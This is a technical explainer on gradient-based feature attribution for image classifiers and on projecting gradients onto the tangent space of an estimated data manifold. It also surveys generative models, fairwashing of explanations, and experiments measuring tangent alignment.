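# Constraining feature-attribution gradients to the data manifold

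## Input gradients, data manifolds and generative models

A feature attribution scores each value in a model's input by how much it mattered to a prediction. For an image classifier, the input values are pixel intensities, and the most direct attribution is the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows an example using a photograph of a gazelle and a neural network that scores photographs for many classes. It plots how fast the gazelle score changes with each pixel, with brighter dots for larger derivatives. The result is mostly speckle. The bright dots match only roughly the regions a person would pick out, and many look randomly scattered.

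One response is to keep only the part of the derivative that corresponds to realistic changes in the photograph. The data manifold gives a geometric account of which changes are realistic, and researchers estimate it with generative models, which learn to produce realistic data.

### The input gradient

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input, with three values per pixel in a colour photograph, and $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$. The prediction is the class with the highest score. The input gradient for class $c$ is the vector of partial derivatives

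$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_d} \right).$$

Each entry is a rate of change. For a small alteration $\delta$ of the image,

$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i},$$

so the gradient gives the approximate effect of any small alteration, whether it touches one pixel or all of them. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes derivatives during training, yields the whole vector in a single backward pass through the network.

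The gradient is computed for a chosen output, so the same photograph has one gradient for "gazelle" and another for "zebra". Researchers usually use the raw class score, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justify this choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by pointing out that a class can gain probability merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

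The gradient is also strictly local, so an input value can matter a lot even when its derivative is zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains a toy network whose two inputs reach the output through a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive signals and otherwise outputs zero. When both inputs are −1, the unit is off and both derivatives are zero. The unit is on at a reference input, so moving between the two points changes the output, which the gradient at the first point does not reflect.

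### Attributions built from the gradient

The oldest of the common methods is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. It discards the sign of each derivative and keeps the largest of the three colour channels $k$ at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|.$$

The map contains information despite the speckle. Simonyan and colleagues used it to initialize a segmentation algorithm, drew a box around the resulting region, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object localization competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on class labels, not boxes.

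Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value itself:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, gradient times input is $x_i w_i$, exactly the amount that input $i$ adds to the score. *Not Just a Black Box* explains that in a deep network, the product estimates, to first order, how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The resulting pictures tend to look sharper, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product. Also, if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always receives zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on it.

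SmoothGrad starts from the observation that derivatives fluctuate. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another that looked identical to the eye, and along the way the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, although the classification stayed correct throughout. They therefore add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

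Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best in their pictures, and using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct answer to compare with. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the plain gradient is as local as an attribution can be, and that SmoothGrad's averaging gives up a little of that precision. A fourth method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

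### The data manifold

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) observes that choosing pixel values at random, however many times, would for practical purposes never produce an image that a person would accept as a photograph. Photographs are extremely rare among pixel grids. They are also smoothly connected to one another, because a photograph can always be deformed slightly and remain a photograph.

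The manifold hypothesis combines these two properties by proposing that real data lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold's dimension is roughly the number of independent ways a realistic image can change and remain realistic. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates this number from each image's nearest neighbours and finds only 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fact that networks can learn from photographs also supports the hypothesis indirectly. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so learning would be hopeless if all 150,528 dimensions counted.

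Suppose, for example, that the plane represents all possible inputs and that real data lie only on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space, because any short piece of it looks like a straight line. It runs vertically at the point (1, 0), so the vertical directions form the tangent space there. A vertical step of 0.1 from this point leads to (1, 0.1), which is only about 0.005 from the circle, while a horizontal step of the same length ends 0.1 away. If the gradient at (1, 0) is (3, 1), its tangent component is (0, 1) and its normal component, at right angles to the circle, is (3, 0).

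The same split works in any number of dimensions. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines the tangent space at a point $x$ of a $k$-dimensional manifold as the $k$-dimensional set of directions $v$ for which $x + v$ stays close to the manifold when $v$ is small. Every gradient then splits uniquely into a tangent component and a normal component. For a handwritten digit, slight rotation is a tangent direction. It changes many pixels at once, so the rotated digit can be far from the original in pixel distance but close to it along the manifold.

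This is an idealisation. Real data scatter around such a surface, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that its dimension may also differ from one region to another and that it may have singular points, where it is not smooth. Nobody knows the true shape of the manifold of photographs, so any method that confines a gradient to the manifold can only confine it to an estimate of that shape.

### Generative models as estimates of the manifold

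Most generative models use a network $g$, called the decoder or generator, to turn a code $z$ into an artificial data point $g(z)$. The code is a list of numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and the space of possible codes is called the latent space. If a code has only $k$ entries and $g$ is smooth, the outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which researchers can use as an estimate of the data manifold.

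**Variational autoencoders.** A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a second network, the encoder, which assigns each image a small cloud of codes. Training pushes the decoder to rebuild the image from its code and pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian. VAEs are the convenient choice for work on gradients because the encoder finds the code of a given photograph, and the derivatives of the decoder at that code (the decoder Jacobian) yield a tangent space. VAEs generate less convincing images than some rivals. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute this to training by likelihood, which a model can raise without limit by concentrating probability on the manifold, even if it distributes that probability wrongly along the manifold. This flaw is probably less damaging for gradients than for image generation, because gradients depend more on where the manifold lies than on how probability is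 distributed along it. The size of the latent space is a greater worry. Bordt and colleagues note that the best VAEs need codes almost as long as the image, and a tangent space with nearly as many dimensions as the input excludes almost no directions.

**Generative adversarial networks.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. If the generator's input codes are short, its outputs lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. The standard design has no encoder, so placing an existing photograph on the surface requires a search for the code whose output most resembles it, and the best match may still be noticeably different. Training can also stall because the original objective gives the generator no direction for improvement when its surface and that of real images do not overlap.

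**Normalizing flows.** A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so every image has exactly one code and decoding loses nothing. It also assigns each image an explicit probability density,

$$p(x) = p_Z(z) \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \right|.$$

A flow is invertible, so its code must be as long as the image, and the architecture alone does not single out a low-dimensional surface. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, argue that a well-trained flow still produces almost only points near the data manifold. They treat the flow as a change of coordinates that shrinks the gradient in directions orthogonal to the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues warn that to fit data on a very thin surface, a flow has to stretch space so much that its inverse becomes numerically unreliable. The two positions are compatible because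 Dombrowski and colleagues assume that the data fill a layer of small but nonzero thickness, and the warning applies more strongly the thinner the actual layer is.

**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise. It trains on real images with noise of many strengths added, and learns, for each strength, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Generation starts from pure noise and follows those directions until an image emerges. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report a proof by Pidstrigach that such a model recovers the correct manifold even if the learned directions are somewhat wrong, as long as the error stays bounded and the simulation of the process is exact. This is a stronger guarantee than VAEs or flows have. But the model represents the manifold only implicitly, through a procedure that pulls unrealistic images towards realistic ones, and has no short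 code or single decoder to differentiate. Latent diffusion models regain a smaller latent space by running the process on the codes of an autoencoder.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

Dombrowski and colleagues start with a photograph of a face that their classifier labels "not blond". They take repeated small steps along the input gradient until the classifier confidently labels the image "blond". The only difference from the original resembles unstructured noise. The new image is an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people see no relevant change, yet the model's prediction changes. When they take the steps in the latent space of a generative model instead, they reach a "blond" image that differs from the original in visibly meaningful ways. This image is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that receives a different prediction and is used to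 explain the original prediction.

The boundary between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is less obvious than the example suggests. The same optimisation can produce both, by looking for an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ and receives a desired prediction. The survey *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates them by purpose, since an attacker wants an imperceptible change and rarely cares about the data manifold. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that purposes overlap, since an attacker may well want a realistic image. Freiesleben instead uses the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be, though it has to be as close to the original as possible. A classifier that never errs therefore has no adversarial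 examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3.

That argument seems right as a matter of definition, but it gives little help to someone computing a gradient, who does not know the true label of every altered image. Dombrowski and colleagues use the more practical criterion that a counterfactual must lie on the data manifold.

Constraining a gradient to the data manifold is meant to reveal meaningful changes to the input. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the constrained gradient is easier to understand than the raw one, and whether it is still faithful to the model, meaning that it reflects what the model actually uses. A constrained gradient can be clear without being faithful because it depends on both the classifier and the generative model, and its clarity may come from the generative model alone. Smilkov and colleagues allowed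 that the speckle in raw gradients might be accurate, since scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If so, a method that removes the speckle also removes accurate information about the classifier.

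## Why an unconstrained gradient can point away from the data

Training and testing both use examples on or near the data manifold, so neither directly constrains a classifier's outputs elsewhere. The normal component of the input gradient describes how a score would change if the input moved off the manifold. It can therefore be large, and even random, without affecting accuracy.

If two classifiers give the same score to every point on the manifold, their scores also change at the same rate in every direction along it. Their gradients there therefore have the same tangent component and can differ only in the normal component. The normal component can still make up most of the gradient, because there are far more normal directions than tangent ones. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has perhaps 40 tangent directions and more than 150,000 normal ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*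 (2026) describes a model's behaviour far from the data as extrapolation, because training never included such inputs.

Training constrains the outputs only at a finite set of points on the manifold, so it does not fully determine the tangent component either, but it does constrain it indirectly. A path along the manifold from an image of a 3 to an image of an 8 must end with a higher score for "8", so the derivatives along the path must add up to that increase, though their values at individual points can vary. A path that leaves the manifold and never returns does not reach another example, so training does not constrain the sum of the derivatives along it.

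### A linear example

Suppose that all data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$ and that the model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ everywhere, where $w_1$ is the tangent component and $w_2$ the normal component. Training starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a squared error and a step size $\eta$, the update for a data point $x = (x_1, 0)$ with target $y$ is

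$$\Delta w = -\eta \, (f(x) - y) \, x = -\eta \, (f(x) - y) \, (x_1, 0).$$

Every update is a multiple of a data point, so its second entry is zero and $w_2$ keeps its random starting value throughout training. If the best value of $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ starts at 3, training ends at $w = (1, 3)$. The squared length of the gradient is $1 + 9 = 10$, and nine tenths of that comes from the component off the manifold. A saliency map would rate $x_2$ as three times as important as $x_1$, although $x_2$ is zero in all the data and has never affected a prediction.

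*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) works out this example for any number of dimensions and shows that ReLU networks have the same problem. When the data lie in a flat subspace, the derivative in directions normal to it depends on the initial values of parameters that training cannot change. Image collections contain simple cases of this, such as the corner pixels in MNIST (a standard set of small images of handwritten digits), which have the same value in every image. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) shows that the weights attached to such pixels keep their initial values unless training includes a term that shrinks them.

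How large is the leftover component in a network? Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, answer this for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, in which training changes only the first layer's weights. The data lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions empty. If $a$ hidden units are active at a data point, then with high probability over the random start

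$$\| \text{normal component} \| \ \geq \ \sqrt{\frac{a \, \ell}{2 m d}},$$

and a matching upper bound is exactly twice as large. With half the units active and nine tenths of the dimensions empty, the normal component has a length between about 0.47 and 0.95.

That is a lot for an image. If each pixel has a value of around 1, the image has a length of around $\sqrt{d}$, and a far shorter step off the subspace can change the prediction. Melamed and colleagues prove that such a step exists if the empty dimensions sufficiently outnumber the hidden units. They also show that a single direction works for every data point, though the step's length varies. The weights that give the gradient its component off the subspace therefore also produce adversarial examples.

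### Weight decay, noise and curvature

Most differences between real training and the linear example weaken the argument. The simplest is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it affects the output on the data. With decay strength $\lambda$, an unused weight shrinks by a factor of $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps, and Melamed and colleagues show that the upper bound on the normal component shrinks by the same factor. This can be slow. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, plain gradient descent needs about 46,000 steps to reduce an unused weight tenfold. In the linear example, $w_2$ would then be 0.3, while fitting the data would keep $w_1$ near 1, so the off-manifold share of the squared length would fall from 90% to about 8%.

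Starting from smaller weights has a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller weights increased the step off the data subspace needed to change a prediction, but left attacks within the subspace about as easy as before. This is good evidence for the argument, because the starting weights should matter only in directions where training does not change them.

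Real data also lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. If the points in the linear example scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, each update has a small second entry, so training begins to change $w_2$, but on very weak evidence. He and colleagues find that chance correlations between the scatter and the targets leave $w_2$ with a size of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$ after training on $N$ examples. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it takes about 10,000 examples to bring $w_2$ down to order 1, and many more to make it small. Gradient descent also takes time proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ to get there, and in their experiments ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones. The scatter may also contain variations that people cannot see but that predict the label, in which case the normal component is not arbitrary.

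Curvature is a more basic difficulty. On the circle of radius 1, the horizontal direction is normal at (1, 0) but tangent at (0, 1). Training a linear model on data from the whole circle therefore changes both of its weights. The proofs about weights that training cannot change cover only flat data, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

Some of the reasoning in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) probably applies to attribution gradients too. The paper points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only by adding multiples of the inputs the layer has received. The learned part of the weights therefore stays within the span of those inputs, and only the random initial part can lie outside it. The paper trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that the network's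 derivatives became increasingly concentrated in the main directions in which its internal signals vary. On this account, training pulls gradients towards the data, and any component that points away is left over from the initial weights.

Leftover random starting weights are only one cause of speckle. Bordt and colleagues followed a network's input gradients through training. At the start, the gradients were no closer to the tangent space than random vectors. They aligned with it rapidly in the early steps, then drifted away again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Leftover weights explain the poor start but not the later decline, since they do not grow. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier with perfect test accuracy can have gradients orthogonal to the manifold at nearly half of its data points, so good generalisation does not prevent the problem. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness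 Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) identifies another cause of speckle in the network's architecture, which affects how sharply its output can vary between neighbouring inputs. Accuracy on real data does little to correct any of these causes.

### Setting the normal component at will

So far the normal component has been an accident of training. It can also be a deliberate choice, and here curvature is no obstacle. Suppose the data manifold is the set of points where some smooth function $\varphi$ equals zero. For any number $c$, the model

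$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c \, \varphi(x)$$

agrees with $f$ on all data, because the added term is zero there. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \tilde f(x) = \nabla f(x) + c \, \nabla \varphi(x).$$

Since $\varphi$ does not change along the manifold, $\nabla\varphi$ has no tangent component, so the two gradients differ only in their components normal to the manifold.

For the circle, we can use $\varphi(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, whose gradient at the point (1, 0) is (2, 0). If the original model's gradient there is (3, 1), adding $c\varphi$ to the model changes it to (0, 1) when $c = -1.5$ and to (203, 1) when $c = 100$. All three models make identical predictions at every point on the circle.

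The number $c$ can also vary from place to place, since the extra term this adds to the gradient is a multiple of $\varphi$ and vanishes on the manifold. A $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space has $d - k$ independent normal directions, and the gradient's component along each can be chosen in a similar way. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a smooth model with any desired normal component always exists, so someone can choose almost any picture as the explanation. If the gradient and the chosen picture are both scaled to values between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between them need be no more than $k/d$. For MNIST images with 784 pixels and an assumed 30-dimensional manifold, that is less than 0.04.

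Anders and colleagues use the word "fairwashing" because a company could exploit this freedom to hide discrimination. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants on gender (coded as 1 or −1) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient consists of those weights, so the bias is visible in it. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender now accounts for less than 0.1% of the total absolute weight, although its effect on the decisions is unchanged. Projecting either gradient onto the plane where the data lie gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which makes the bias visible again.

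The example is deliberately crude, and an auditor might question two enormous weights that cancel. With images, nobody knows the function $\varphi$, so Anders and colleagues approximated the construction by training. They fine-tuned a copy of a trained network to match the original's outputs while producing an explanation for every image that looked like a drawing of the number 42. They did this on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR10, for the gradient, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

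The manipulation worked on test images as well as training images. The manipulated explanations scored about 0.8 against the drawing on the structural similarity index, where 1 means that two pictures are identical. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST, where it fell from 98.97% to no lower than 98.84%, and on FashionMNIST, where it fell from 94.72% to no lower than 94.48%. On CIFAR10 it fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, depending on the explanation method. The CIFAR10 copies therefore classified the data slightly differently, and a small part of the change in their explanations may reflect real changes in behaviour.

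Projection can test that possibility, because it removes anything normal to the manifold and leaves the rest. After Anders and colleagues projected the explanations onto an estimate of the tangent space, those of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again, so most of the manipulation had been off the manifold. The projected explanations were also considerably less noisy, as one would expect if much of the noise comes from directions that training leaves undetermined. Anders and colleagues then tried to manipulate the projected explanations directly, with much less success, even when they more than doubled the weight on matching the drawing. To change the tangent component, an attacker has to change how the model treats real data, which shows up in its outputs.

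Averaging gradients is not a substitute for projection, because the gradients being averaged may contain the spurious term and averaging does not remove it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that are identical wherever data occur and in which a certain variable is irrelevant to the prediction. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, correctly gave the variable no importance in one model but gave it some in the other.

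### A shift in the scores that projection does not remove

A classifier with several classes has another kind of freedom, which has nothing to do with the manifold. It turns its scores $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities with the softmax,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, on or off the manifold, but the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own. Since $g$ does not have to be zero on the data, its gradient can point along the manifold, and projection does not remove it.

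Suppose that at the same point (1, 0) on the circle, the "gazelle" score has gradient (3, 1) and the "zebra" score has gradient (1, 2). Adding $g(x) = 10x_2$ to both scores changes the gradients to (3, 11) and (1, 12). The tangent component for "gazelle" grows from 1 to 11, although the classifier's predictions stay the same. Even the original value of 1 is misleading. It suggests that a small upward step makes the input more gazelle-like, but the same step raises the zebra score twice as fast, so "gazelle" becomes less likely relative to "zebra".

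The remedy is to differentiate something that the shift cannot alter. One option is the difference between two scores, whose gradient in the example is (2, −1) before and after the shift. Another is the logarithm of the probability, with the gradient

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \, \nabla S_j,$$

where the shift cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because they also respond to rival scores, but the prediction depends only on how the scores compare, so a fall in a rival's score is a legitimate part of the explanation.

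Each option has a drawback. A score difference explains only why the classifier favors "gazelle" over a particular rival, such as "zebra", and someone has to choose the rival. The gradient of the log-probability is close to zero when the classifier is very confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small disturbances from training can then dominate it. They add that a ripple of height $\varepsilon$ and frequency $m$ in the loss changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change a derivative by as much as $\varepsilon m$. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 can change a derivative by 10. The effect in practice depends on how smooth the network is. None of these options removes the normal component, so the gradient of a score difference still needs projection to exclude unrealistic changes.

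The gradients of single scores show recognisable structure in ordinary networks, which is puzzling if the scores are so unconstrained. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of the data, in which $e^{S_c(x)}$ can be read, up to a constant, as the probability density of input $x$ within class $c$. The gradient of $S_c$ then points towards inputs that are more typical of the class, and it should look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density resembles the true one. If the density peaks on the manifold, it has no slope in the normal directions there. Bordt and colleagues prove that, for data spread uniformly around a manifold, the gradients lie in the tangent space when the implicit density matches the true one.

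To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second had an extra training term, called score matching, which pulls the implicit density towards that of the data. The third had a term meant to push it away, and the fourth had only a penalty on large gradients. To judge the implicit densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class score uphill, and recorded how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class in the result.

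| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the gradients broadly followed the same pattern: they looked clearest in the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest in the one whose density had moved away from the data. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks with the clearest gradients kept the most accuracy, and the one with the noisiest kept the least.

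These results support the link between density and clarity, but they do not rule out other explanations. The gradient penalty contains no explicit model of the data, yet it beat score matching in the table. The score-matching term also penalizes large gradients as one of its two main parts, so smoothness alone may explain much of the improvement. However, a wider search over settings found a score-matched network with 75.37% accuracy whose generated images reached 85.64%, though Srinivas and Fleuret do not report a comparable search for the gradient penalty. The pixel test is also limited because an image with replaced pixels is no longer realistic.

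In a test that bears directly on faithfulness, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in images for the baseline network. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the baseline's own at identifying pixels the baseline could do without. A clear gradient from one classifier can therefore predict which pixels another needs, presumably because both have learned from the same data.

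## Measuring how closely an explanation follows the data

If the normal component makes gradients hard to read, attributions with less of it should look clearer. To test this, Bordt and colleagues measured how much of each attribution lies in the tangent space, then asked people to compare pictures of the attributions.

Bordt and colleagues worded the hypothesis in two ways. In the full 2022 paper, they proposed that gradient-based attributions are "more structured and explanatory" the more closely they align with the tangent space of the data manifold, and called this alignment a "necessary criterion" for meaningful explanations. In the 2023 workshop version, they dropped the word "necessary" and wrote that better aligned attributions are more "perceptually-aligned", meaning that people can see interpretable structure in them. Under the first version, an attribution at right angles to the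 tangent space would not count as an explanation, however accurately it described the classifier. The second version is a claim about how attributions look, which is what the experiments tested.

### The tangent fraction

To measure alignment, Bordt and colleagues project an attribution $E$ onto the tangent space at the data point $x$ and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole attribution:

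$$T(E) = \frac{\| P_x E \|}{\| E \|}.$$

This tangent fraction is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. On the circle, the gradient (3, 1) at the point (1, 0) has the tangent component (0, 1), so its tangent fraction is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The squared lengths of the tangent and normal components add to the squared length of the gradient, so a fraction of 0.32 means about 10% of the squared length is tangent.

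Even a random vector has a tangent fraction above 0, typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each of its $d$ coordinates accounts on average for $1/d$ of its squared length. If the axes are rotated so that the first $k$ span the tangent space, the first $k$ coordinates together account for $k/d$ of the squared length, and the tangent fraction is about the square root of that. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}024$, this is about 0.1, and only attributions that score clearly higher have a systematic relation to the manifold.

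Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove a result that gives the fraction a second meaning, in terms of the model's behaviour. Add small Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input. An output $f$ then changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. If only the normal part of the noise, $u_\perp$, reaches the model, the average square is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's normal component. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero,

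$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u_\perp) - f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u) - f(x)]^2} \;\to\; 1 - T(\nabla f)^2.$$

For a gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.32, about 90% of the model's squared response to slight random noise comes from the part of the noise that points off the manifold. For stronger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

### Data with a known manifold

Bordt and colleagues made an artificial dataset, MNIST32, so that they would have exact tangent spaces to project onto. They trained a variational autoencoder with a 10-dimensional latent space on MNIST, and a labelling network to recover the original labels from the codes and the reconstructed images. The labelling network was 96% accurate on test images. They then decoded new random codes into 32 by 32 pixel images and labelled them with this network, discarding most of those it classified with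 low confidence. Every image in MNIST32 lies exactly on the decoder's 10-dimensional surface, and the decoder Jacobian gives the surface's tangent space at each image. They trained the classifier under study only on these artificial digits.

The measure works only if a small latent space can produce good images. The best variational autoencoders have large latent spaces, which make the measure uninformative. If $k$ is 90% of $d$, a random vector has a tangent fraction of about 0.95, and if $k = d$, every vector scores exactly 1.

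For harder images, Bordt and colleagues estimated the data manifold. They passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions, with the original labels, as the new dataset. For CIFAR10, the autoencoder's code had 144 entries and each image had 3,072, so the chance level is about 0.2.

Both procedures remove the slight scatter that real data have around a manifold. That scatter gives training some influence over the normal component, as He and colleagues showed for flat data, so gradients may be less aligned on these cleaned datasets than on the originals.

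### Four attribution methods on six datasets

Besides MNIST32 and CIFAR10, the datasets were an enlarged version of MNIST32, handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and photographs of retinas with and without diabetic damage. Bordt and colleagues measured the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient on each one.

The raw gradient scored above chance on every dataset but was generally the least aligned of the four methods. On MNIST32, its mean tangent fraction was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for Input × Gradient and a chance level of 0.1. So even on simple digits, about nine tenths of a typical gradient's squared length lay outside the tangent space. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs, raised the gradient's mean to 0.68.

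Input × Gradient aligned best with the manifold on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad did on EMNIST and the two medical datasets. Image size also seems to matter. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST32 digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the manifold kept its shape and its 10 dimensions, but the chance level fell to 0.012. All four methods became less aligned, and SmoothGrad now beat the raw gradient, which it had not done on the small digits. That earlier result contradicts their general statement that all three alternatives improved on the gradient on every dataset. They also repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, retraining the autoencoder each time. The methods kept the same order in nine repetitions, and in the tenth none of the alternatives improved on the gradient.

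The result for the X-rays is less certain. Bordt and colleagues give the chance level as 0.20, but the dimensions they list, 7,168 for the code and 57,344 for the image, imply 0.35. The lower value would be correct if the images had three colour channels instead of the one they list. The difference matters because the tangent fractions they plot for this dataset range from roughly 0.15 to 0.40.

Part of Input × Gradient's advantage may come from the image rather than the classifier. In a dataset of digit images, some background pixels are always black. No tangent direction changes these pixels, so any gradient on them is normal to the manifold, and multiplying it by the pixel value of zero removes it. This would improve alignment somewhat even if the classifier had learned nothing.

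Two later studies used the same kind of measurement. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that recognise faces in 64 by 64 pixel photographs, taking the tangent spaces from the autoencoder of the Stable Diffusion image generator. The mean tangent fractions were about 0.15 and 0.18, only marginally above chance, so the clear margin on MNIST32 does not carry over to all photographs. Peng and colleagues then continued training with an added reward for alignment. In the second network, this raised the fraction from 0.18 to 0.41 while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. The gradients looked increasingly meaningful as alignment rose, which supports the hypothesis more directly than comparing attribution methods does. However, Peng and colleagues relied on example pictures and recruited no participants to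 judge them.

In *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) found Integrated Gradients less aligned with the data manifold than the raw gradient on MNIST and CIFAR10, for all four common choices of reference input. This conflicts with the ranking by Bordt and colleagues and suggests that the method's alignment depends heavily on the reference and the network. Simpson and colleagues also report that Integrated Gradients falls well below chance on CIFAR10, but they use the wrong value for chance. They measure the square of the tangent fraction, for which chance is $k/d$, or about 0.05 on CIFAR10, and compare it with $\sqrt{k/d}$, or about 0.22. A score of 0.1 is below the value they use but twice the correct one. The error does not affect the ranking of the methods, since squaring preserves their order at each image.

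### What people saw in the attributions

Bordt and colleagues also split attributions for MNIST32 into tangent and normal components and displayed them separately. The normal components looked like unrelated spots of positive and negative attribution. The tangent components had visible shapes, many of them in plausible places. For example, in an image of a 3, the strokes that would complete an 8 received negative attribution.

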